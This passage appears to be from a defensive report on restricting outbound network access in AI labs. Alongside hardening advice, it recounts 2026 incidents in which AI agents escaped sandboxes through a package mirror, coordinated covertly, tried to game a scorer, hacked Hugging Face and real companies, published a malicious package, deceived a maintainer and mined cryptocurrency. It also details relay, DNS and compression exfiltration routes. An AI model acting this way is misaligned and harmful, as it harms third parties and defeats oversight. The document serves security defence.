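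A proxy is a server that makes requests on behalf of other machines. Under a default-deny policy, machines can reach the outside network only through the proxy. The proxy looks up each domain name itself, so a request for an approved name goes to the approved site. It can also require a separate credential from each project, so that its log shows which project made each request.

Encrypted traffic normally reveals only the site's name and the amount of data to a proxy. To tell a download from an upload, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. Every machine must then trust the proxy's certificate, and many of the group's secrets pass through one server. Decryption is probably worthwhile for a few sites where uploads are a real danger and excessive for the rest.

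*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic asks for a stricter default, in which the sandbox can reach only the API of the model under test and the API keys are kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this setup before every evaluation. Anthropic asked for this after Claude models got into real systems through internet access that had mistakenly been left open in an outside evaluator's environment.

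A short allowlist can also fail against a capable agent. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* recounts a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, told to escape its sandbox, gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's engineers have put the most effort into containment, which includes egress controls, and many of the most surprising security failures have happened there.

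The last level removes the outbound route altogether. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes this for laboratories that need protection from the most capable states. In the draft standard, the model development network has no external connections and contains separate enclaves for the machines that handle weights. Large transfers out of an enclave would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, and they speculate about carrying updates between sites once a day.

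Laboratories are still finding out how much such isolation reduces productivity. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to soon deploy isolated systems for running models. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. A university group could keep open projects behind a proxy and remove the outbound route only for jobs that read confidential data.

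### How an approved site becomes a relay

Many sites that researchers need let anyone publish content. If the allowlist includes Hugging Face, an intruder can open an account there, put commands in a public file, and have malicious code on the cluster read it. The code can use the intruder's token to upload stolen files to the same account. A proxy that checks only the site's name can't distinguish this traffic from a researcher's.

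On May 26, 2026, OpenAI agents that could reach the web through an internal cache used exposed Hugging Face tokens to set up a small proxy program on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent sent a Google search through the proxy five minutes later. An approved site that runs its users' programs can therefore give access to unapproved sites.

In July, agents that had broken into Hugging Face's servers controlled those servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A script on each server fetched a command file from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. An outbound filter on the servers would have been very unlikely to block Hugging Face's own website, although requests every five seconds might have stood out in a log.

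Commercial model APIs and hosted experiment trackers carry the same risk, because a program can send files to the attacker's account using the attacker's key. The proxy can prevent this by adding the laboratory's key itself and rejecting any request that contains a different one.

For model hubs and code sites, the proxy can allow downloads from named repositories and block uploads. An attacker who controls one of those repositories can still use it to send commands to the workload. Copying approved files into an internal store, as with packages and models, removes the need for a live connection.

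### Routes through other services

A machine with no direct route to the internet can still reach it through an internal service that has one. This transitive path can exist even when the machine's own firewall rules are correct, so an administrator who checks only those rules will miss it.

| Service | How it can carry traffic | How to close the path |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | It fetches a package that the attacker published, or a flaw lets users choose any address | Serve only approved packages, and let the mirror reach only the registries it copies |
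| Web cache | It fetches the page a workload asks for, and the page's address can contain stolen data | Serve saved copies, and approve live fetching case by case |
| Name server | It forwards lookups to a server that the attacker runs | Answer only for internal names and approved domains |
| Cloud API | It lets a program write to a storage bucket in the attacker's own cloud account | Restrict the connection to the group's own accounts and buckets |
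| Private link | It leads to another network that has internet access | Allow only the one service needed at the far end |

The name server is easy to overlook as a route out of the network because almost every program needs one. Suppose an attacker owns the domain example.net. Malicious code sends the internal name server a lookup for a made-up hostname containing a stolen token, followed by ".example.net". The internal server has no record of that name, so it forwards the query to the attacker's name server for that domain. The attacker reads the token in the query and can put a command in the reply. A full hostname can have about 250 characters, so a 40-character token fits in one lookup. If workloads reach the web only through a proxy, the proxy can look up outside names for them, and administrators can configure the internal name server to reject those lookups.

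A private connection to a cloud provider's storage service may reach every customer's buckets. Many groups give isolated machines such a connection and assume it reaches only their own. Unless a rule limits the connection to particular accounts, a program can use an attacker's credential to upload files without touching the public internet.

To find indirect routes out of a sandbox, an operator can list every service the sandbox can reach and check, from each service's own machine, whether it can contact an outside test server. The operator can then try to make the service contact that server through an ordinary request from the sandbox. Even if this fails, the service needs its own default-deny rule, because someone may later find a flaw that makes it a route. The operator should repeat these checks for the services behind it.

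On July 9, an OpenAI agent took over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. The company's network controls blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet, so it connected through the package server instead.

### Keeping workloads away from their own network rules

That direct attempt presumably failed because the controls ran outside the virtual machine. Anyone with administrator rights on a machine can delete the firewall rules on it, so a separate gateway, or the system that hosts the virtual machines, should enforce the rules.

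A workload with broad rights in the cloud account can bypass even a separate gateway by adding a firewall rule, giving a machine a public address, connecting two networks, or starting a new machine in a less restricted network. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. The load balancers potentially exposed a limited part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI then added controls to prevent workloads from creating public load balancers.

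Administrators should therefore deny these permissions to every role that a workload can use, and allow network changes only from a separate account, with a second person's approval. On many cloud Kubernetes clusters, a user who can create a "LoadBalancer" service gets a public address with it, so Kubernetes permissions need particular care. If Ray's head machine is allowed to start workers, it should be limited to one fixed type of machine, on the restricted network, with no public address.

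An operator can check this by using a workload's own credential to try to create a test firewall rule and a public address. The provider should refuse both.

### Limiting how much data can leave

The weights of large models are hard to copy quickly, which gives defenders an unusual advantage. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced limits on the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that it would probably catch a thief before the copying finished, even if the thief had extensive access to its systems. To set up the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving, and this had already improved its ability to detect intruders.

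A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 13 minutes to leave the network at 10 gigabits per second and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression must leave a model fast enough to run, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. They report compressing weights by 16 to 100 times.

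| Outbound limit | 1 TB, uncompressed | 1 TB, compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |

The 16-fold figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens (pieces of text), and its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6%. If the original used the usual 16 bits per parameter, the compression was closer to 14-fold. The higher figures are based partly on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model, which is weaker evidence than a working copy. But larger models seemed easier to compress, so a defender should not count on an attacker needing as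 long as it takes to transfer the uncompressed weights.

Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody might notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, which gives a thief who needs *T* days a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of finishing unnoticed. If the daily chance of detection is 10%, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds 38% of the time, and one who needs 14 hours succeeds 94% of the time. A limit on transfer speed therefore needs an alert on unusual volumes and a person who can act on it the same day.

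The limit on outbound data also has to apply to the total sent by all machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers at once. The thief could stay under a generous limit on each server and still finish quickly.

Rinberg and colleagues focus mainly on thieves who hide weights inside a model's ordinary answers, which can't be detected from traffic volume alone. Their defense reruns the model on a separate server and checks whether it could plausibly have produced each word. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200. For a 1 TB model on a system that sends out 1,000 GB a day, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks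 whether its outputs come from a particular set of weights.

#### Choosing a limit

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that volume limits work because, if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. Legitimate users also need to send data, which makes it harder to set a tight limit. The paper suggests compressing text answers more heavily, which would allow a tighter limit because text compresses better than weights.

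A research group can often set a low limit on outbound traffic because most of its traffic is inbound. Suppose a group downloads several terabytes of data a day but sends out only 20 GB of results. With a daily outbound limit of 20 GB, stealing a 1 TB model would take 50 days, or about three with 16-fold compression. The group could still send its results in short bursts, whereas a constant limit of 2 megabits per second would make those transfers very slow.

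Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit on outbound data in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. They note that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter occupies 14 GB, which takes about three hours to send at 10 megabits per second, even without compression. Groups that train models of this size should rely more on restricting destinations and access.

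#### What laboratories report now

In February 2026, Anthropic still listed bandwidth limits among its main protections for weights, but said only that they make stealing multi-terabyte models slower and easier to detect. According to a security blogger's reading, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the limits were also among the ten controls in the company's August report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limits are or how much traffic bypasses them. OpenAI's plans after the July break-in include detecting unusual volumes on approved connections. Neither company gives a figure for its limit in these documents.

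#### What a volume limit misses

A limit on outbound bandwidth won't protect small secrets, because they can be sent so quickly. At 10 megabits per second, a 40-character token takes 32 microseconds to send, and 1,000 interview transcripts of 60 KB each take 48 seconds. The limit won't protect source code or a description of a new training method either. It also does little to stop an agent from attacking other organizations, because such attacks may need very little traffic.

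A thief with a credential for the storage bucket may avoid the limit by copying the weights straight to another cloud account or downloading them from outside, because neither route passes through the laboratory's gateway. Anthropic's February report describes two controls that address this. One prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and the other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even when the credential is valid.

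### Moving a working group to default-deny

A group that turns on default-deny all at once will break most of its jobs and probably turn it off again within hours. The following plan takes roughly one or two months for a group with a few dozen projects.

1. Log all outbound connections for two weeks without blocking any. Record the project, machine, destination and volume in each direction. Ask researchers about jobs that run less often, such as a monthly evaluation.

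2. Build the allowlist from real use. For the interview project, the log might show PyPI, Hugging Face, an experiment tracker and a model API. The first two can move to internal copies, while the others go through the proxy with keys that it adds. Ask the project's owner to explain every other destination before approving it. If an intruder is already on the cluster, the intruder's server will be in the log too.

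3. Run the new rules for a few days in a mode that records what they would have blocked. This finds forgotten hostnames while mistakes are still harmless.

4. Block new projects first. They have no old scripts to break, and a standard template can supply the proxy settings. Then move existing projects one at a time, beginning with those that handle weights or confidential data. Publish the date on which the last direct route will close.

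5. Set up a quick route for exceptions before blocking anyone. A request should name the destination, the project, a responsible person and an end date. Aim to answer within an hour during the working day, and have somebody on call before major deadlines. Grant the exception to one project, not to the whole cluster.

6. Close the direct route and test it from an ordinary job. Try an unlisted site by name, by numeric address and over IPv6, and try a lookup of an outside name. All four should fail. Thiergart and colleagues' draft also includes regular exfiltration tests, which a small group can do by trying to send out a large file of random numbers.

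Restrictions on outbound access most often go wrong because exceptions never expire. If a group grants three exceptions a week, it has 156 after a year, and nobody remembers what most of them are for. If each one lasts 30 days unless its owner renews it, the group has about 13 at a time, plus any that were renewed. After introducing more than 100 new controls in 2025, Anthropic still listed reducing exceptions and tracking their timely resolution as work to do.

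Broad allowlist entries do similar damage. An administrator tired of adding storage hostnames individually may approve every address under a cloud provider's domain, including buckets that belong to attackers. Another common mistake is to let traffic bypass the proxy whenever the proxy fails, because an intruder can then evade the restrictions by crashing it. A second proxy costs little and can take over when the first fails, which removes the main reason for allowing the bypass.

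Slow approvals for outbound access can also put data at risk. A researcher who waits three days for access to an external dataset may copy interview transcripts they already have to a laptop and finish the work there, where the network restrictions don't apply. The group should therefore track how long approvals take as well as how many connections it blocks.

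## What happened in 2026 when AI agents met weak research infrastructure

The OpenAI agents that reached the internet through the company's package server in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack, then prove the attack works by retrieving hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

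The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach that server, a package mirror running a product called Artifactory.

### How the package mirror became a way out

Agents had been misusing the mirror since the spring. On May 12, an agent in training that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the mirror soon became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The credential that workloads shared for the mirror was enough to post and read messages, so the agents didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

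On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in the mirror to make themselves administrators. Their activity grew until the mirror crashed on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw. The new mirror came online early on July 6. Within 47 hours, agents used another previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through it.

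The shared credential therefore contributed directly to the June takeover but not to the July escape. It may have contributed indirectly to the escape, because the model behind most of the July activity had trained while the message board and an earlier route to the internet existed. OpenAI had trained this internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part in the July activity.

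The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the release notes for the repaired version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. The agents may not have used all eight, since OpenAI also searched its infrastructure for flaws after the break-in.

### From leaked tokens to 41 servers

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the accounts could upload files and posted the tokens to the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, mentions only two working credentials, and neither source explains the difference. In both versions, the agents got in with credentials that people had left in public. Ayrey found the same kind of leak in thousands of Hugging Face datasets.

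The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make the Hugging Face server processing it return private files, including credentials. By the afternoon, agents were using a second flaw in the same service to run commands on its servers. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of these servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

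One shared credential at Hugging Face carried unrestricted rights over a cluster, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). This hygiene failure probably made the intrusion easier, since an intruder who obtains such a credential doesn't need another flaw to control the cluster.

The agents also took over a security-testing application run by an organization unrelated to either company. The application ran on cloud computers rented from Modal and required no login. The agents relayed their traffic through it because it gave them more freedom than the mirror did. Modal's own platform remained secure.

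Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported that AI agents had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also taken rows from private datasets and a 731 MB private benchmark file from a user's account.

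Most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct them told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This suggests that the agents weren't trying to cause damage, but it doesn't prove good intentions, because a dry run can also show what a stolen credential can do. The agents did make real changes elsewhere, such as starting privileged containers and modifying a private code repository.

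Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but they kept attacking OpenAI. That day, they used another unknown flaw to run code on the mirror and steal the key that signs its administrator credentials. On July 19, some agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over the machine beneath the mirror. Others found the stolen signing key in a part of the mirror's cache that anyone inside could read without a login, and used it to become administrators again. Agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store before the company began shutting down the evaluation that afternoon.

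The agents needed the unknown flaws to get out of the sandbox. After that, they often relied on ordinary gaps: tokens in a public dataset, an application with no login, an unpatched machine and credentials with far too much access.

### What the agents were trying to do

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

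Some of these tasks were probably impossible, because not every flaw in a program allows an attack. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. This is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because an agent can sometimes get the flag another way. An agent that can't succeed in the intended way has a reason to look for a way to cheat. It also works longer, so it has more time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. These two effects can't be separated using these figures.

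METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They shared discoveries and assigned each other work. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the group.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. When METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed to be looking mainly for information about the scorer and 30% for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and considers the two motives hard to tell apart.

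The agents didn't need the attack for either purpose. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit those flags because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have had a perfect score on July 9 without attacking Hugging Face.

The agents also had good reason to know that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. A few held back, including one that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join. METR also reports that ethical concerns stopped a plan to email a dataset's owner under a pretext. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four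 hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

This account comes from six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

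### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six, a Claude model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organization, so there were three incidents.

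All three cases involved a test range built by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' hacking ability. The agents had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. In the prompt, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also didn't limit where the agents could look for the flag.

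In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It got credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

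Setup instructions in another fictional company's files mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure.

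Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed the concern because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates on the sites it visited, and it took the date on the machines, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged. It also went to great lengths to open a PyPI account, including trying to raise money for a phone number. Anthropic considers that effort less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

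When the third model, an internal research version, couldn't reach the fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application ran in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

None of these attacks required much skill. The models exploited weak passwords, services that required no login, credentials on an exposed debugging page and a common type of database attack. The victims' security hygiene therefore mattered as much as the open connection. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

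### The other disclosures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in late July, although it had left the internet connection open on purpose so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

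In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. Another agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. This resembles ExploitGym's impossible tasks, but the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

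Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had also broken into another company during a test. Meta attributed the break-in to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access, according to Shepparton News. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and the test was another capture-the-flag exercise, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said that the model changed the company's internal systems. Meta said in its statement that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, but didn't identify the vulnerability or the victim there, so outsiders can't tell whether a routine update would have prevented the break-in.

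The case involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was much milder. The disclosure came from Frontier Security, a US research firm, not from Moonshot. According to The Standard, the firm reported that the model had got out of a test environment developed by AISI. The model used a loophole in the testing software to look for information on GitHub. ChinaTechNews.com's *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026) compares this to a student noticing that the teacher has left the exam answers on a table. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model's guardrails or the sandbox's configuration.

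Alibaba researchers described an older case in a technical paper on their ROME agent, first posted in December 2025. The company's cloud firewall had flagged unusual traffic from their training machines. During training, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the machines' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks required neither, so the usual explanation for the other cases, that the agent was trying too hard to finish its work, doesn't fit ROME well.

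### Hygiene, unknown flaws and conduct

| Case | Ordinary hygiene failures | Unknown flaws | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Shared mirror credential until July 6; unpatched Linux machine; users' tokens in a public dataset; one credential with full rights over a Hugging Face cluster | Several in the package mirror; at least two in Hugging Face's dataset processing | Hundreds of agents cooperated to cheat on a test, and few stopped after recognizing that Hugging Face was out of scope |
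| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Live internet connection that nobody had checked; poorly protected services at the victim | None that Anthropic calls complex | Recognized that the target was real and continued |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Same open connection; a scanner with usable credentials on it | None that Anthropic calls complex | Suspected that the internet was real, then persuaded itself otherwise |
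| Anthropic, research model | Same open connection; credentials on a public debugging page | None that Anthropic calls complex | Attacked a real company, then stopped on its own |
| AISI | Unrestricted internet access, by choice; faulty prompts | None reported | Tried to deceive real people and to plant malicious code, without success |
| Meta | Live internet connection by mistake | Unclear: Meta mentions a vulnerability but not whether anyone knew of it | Broke into a company and reportedly changed its systems |
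| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Possibly a badly configured sandbox | Possibly a loophole in the testing software | Looked up information on GitHub, with no reported break-in |
| Alibaba's ROME | Training machines that could connect to outside computers | None reported | Mined cryptocurrency that its tasks didn't require |

The distinction between the middle columns is not always clear. The agents discovered the particular flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing, but malicious datasets were a known danger, so keeping powerful credentials off the machines that opened datasets was ordinary security hygiene.

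Only the OpenAI case clearly depended on previously unknown flaws. In most of the others, testing outbound connections before the run would have revealed the way out.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but Mythos 5 runs at AISI were affected far more often. Only one of the institute's 10 affected runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5. AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times, so 21% of those runs were affected.

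Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave in general. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organizations, and it hasn't said how many of its runs had a live connection. AISI counted a wider range of conduct, used a hard task, and gave every agent internet access. Later agents in its runs also reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub, so the runs weren't independent. For comparison, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35.

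The cases aren't independent. The Anthropic and Meta incidents both involved Irregular's test environments and may have resulted from the same mistake. Mythos 5 was involved in two sets of incidents. Nearly all of the disclosures came within about three weeks, after OpenAI's announcement gave other organizations a reason to look for incidents of their own. A laboratory that has never reviewed its transcripts can't disclose incidents it hasn't found, and victims may not report them either, since the two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed them.

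Most of these agents were also taking hacking tests with safety filters turned off. An agent cleaning data or tuning a model has less reason to attack anything, though the OpenAI agent that started probing the package mirror in May was only trying to finish a spreadsheet.

### Did training reward this conduct?

OpenAI found some of the best evidence for this explanation in its own training records. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to give a post a particular date but had no button for doing so. It took administrator rights on its machine, changed the date that way and earned a reward. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward.

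In one of the training runs behind the internal research model, this kind of probing became more common over time. The overall rate of unauthorized contact between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, increased sharply.

Infrastructure was partly to blame. OpenAI says agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the expected tools or internet access didn't work. It had set the impossible spreadsheet task in May by mistake. A broken training environment can therefore teach a model to look for ways around obstacles, and the model can later do the same when it meets a security boundary.

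The evidence has gaps. OpenAI's chart of probing covers only part of one training run, and the company had no comparison model trained without these rewards. METR didn't investigate training. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, although it made up only about 5% of the agents involved. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI gave agents the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents use, in place of the simpler ones it uses for research. Their rate of attacks on infrastructure outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If that result holds up, much of the agents' conduct depended on how OpenAI set up the evaluation, not only on what the model had learned.

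### How much did new capability matter?

OpenAI calls the agents' abilities a critical shift in the security landscape. Their discovery of previously unknown flaws supports this. They found several in one commercial product within a few weeks, and they got through the rebuilt mirror in under two days. METR concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run, but cautioned that it is hard to tell how much cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

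The Anthropic incidents are evidence that model capability was not the main cause. People have guessed weak passwords and planted fake packages for years. The models added persistence, such as trying 9,000 targets in a single run.

Better models can also make an old setting unsafe without anyone changing it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In that case, capability and misconfiguration are the same explanation, since the agents' improvement made the setting a mistake.

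### The case for blaming misconfiguration

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's values. (The harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.) It argues that the models had instructions to attack and believed that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, as the people running the test had told them. The research model stopped when it realized that this was false.

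This is persuasive for much of what happened, but the company has an interest in the conclusion. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 had worked out that its target was real, so a false prompt can't fully excuse what it did next. Anthropic suggests that newer models respond better, since only the newest one stopped, but acknowledges that three incidents in different scenarios aren't a controlled comparison. At the time, it was discussing an outside review with METR.

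AISI's choice to give its agents unrestricted network access was easier to avoid. Willison was most surprised that the institute did this when it had also turned off the developers' filters. The open connection explains how the agents could reach the maintainer of a software project, but not why one of them tried to deceive that maintainer with invented identities.

Closing the direct internet connection would very likely have prevented the Anthropic and AISI incidents, because those agents showed no sign of being able to break out, and perhaps Meta's too. OpenAI had already closed that connection, so to prevent its incident it would have had to stop the mirror from reaching arbitrary sites or use agents that gave up when a task was impossible. Most research groups use models that somebody else trained, so of those two changes, they can only restrict the mirror themselves.

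## Why research groups leave the gaps open

Restricting a package mirror, adding a password and replacing a leaked key are routine tasks that many groups still don't do. There are five plausible explanations, and they call for different remedies. Two studies of practice help test them, but neither looked at how laboratories make security decisions, so much of the evidence comes from incidents.

### Tools that assume a trusted network

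Some groups leave a server open because they followed its instructions. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that Ollama's documented setup for several users makes it listen on every network interface. An operator who follows the documentation without a firewall gets an open server. Ray's developers long defended a similar arrangement, which left isolation to the operator.

The servers that Hou and colleagues tested in 2025 fit this explanation. None of the Jupyter servers that responded let a stranger see its files or running kernels, whereas most of the Ollama servers, which have no login, answered a stranger's requests. The two programs attract different users, but the defaults probably explain much of a gap that large.

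Developers sometimes weaken a default security setting on purpose. Jiang and colleagues went through 40,962 changes to the software that runs Jupyter servers and found 62 that concerned security. Most fixed flaws, but some loosened the settings so that people working alone could get started more easily. One stopped single-user servers from showing warnings about encryption. That is reasonable on a laptop, but many organizations now run the same software on shared networks, where it is risky. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the 62 loosened security, so we don't know how often developers do this.

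Even with insecure defaults, somebody usually still has to open the port, so the tools are not solely to blame. Defaults also can't explain leaked keys, or why OpenAI designed its research workloads to share one credential for the package mirror.

### Rewards for speed and costs for others

Researchers get credit for results but not for preventing break-ins. Suppose a precaution takes two hours, and skipping it adds a 1% chance of a break-in that would make the group lose 100 hours and outsiders lose 900. By skipping it, the group saves two hours and takes on an expected loss of one, so it comes out ahead, but the expected loss for everyone combined is ten hours.

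Much of the damage in 2026 fell on outsiders, including Hugging Face and the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package. AI companies also face pressure from competition. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori says they still have strong reasons to move quickly.

OpenAI's response to early warnings is consistent with this. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a sweep of network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package mirror as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI also resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over the mirror. But OpenAI doesn't explain the June advice, and the staff may simply have underestimated the danger.

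Another possible cause is that people don't know what they are doing wrong. This has some support from *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb, 2025), which surveyed 50 practitioners about why people misuse cloud services for machine learning.

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Not understanding what the service can do | 58% |
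| Poor documentation | 50% |
| Not knowing good practice | 50% |
| Poor code review | 44% |
| Tight deadlines | 34% |
| Services changing too fast | 30% |

The survey is only indirect evidence about security, because none of the 20 misuses it covered involves access control. It was also small. Ben Amor and colleagues invited 421 people, and 42% of respondents had less than a year's experience with cloud computing. Respondents chose reasons from a prepared list, and none added their own, although they could.

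Still, the survey gives good reason to doubt the incentive explanation. Most of the misuses, such as training without saving checkpoints, waste the project's own time or money. Yet for each one, at least 68% of the respondents who considered it a misuse had come across it. If people often make mistakes that waste their own time or money, making them bear the losses from breaches won't be enough to prevent breaches either.

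Groups also already bear a good part of the harm from a breach. After the July break-in, OpenAI rebuilt a cluster and stopped all training and use of the research model responsible. It had a strong incentive to avoid that outcome but didn't foresee it.

### Machines and warnings that nobody owns

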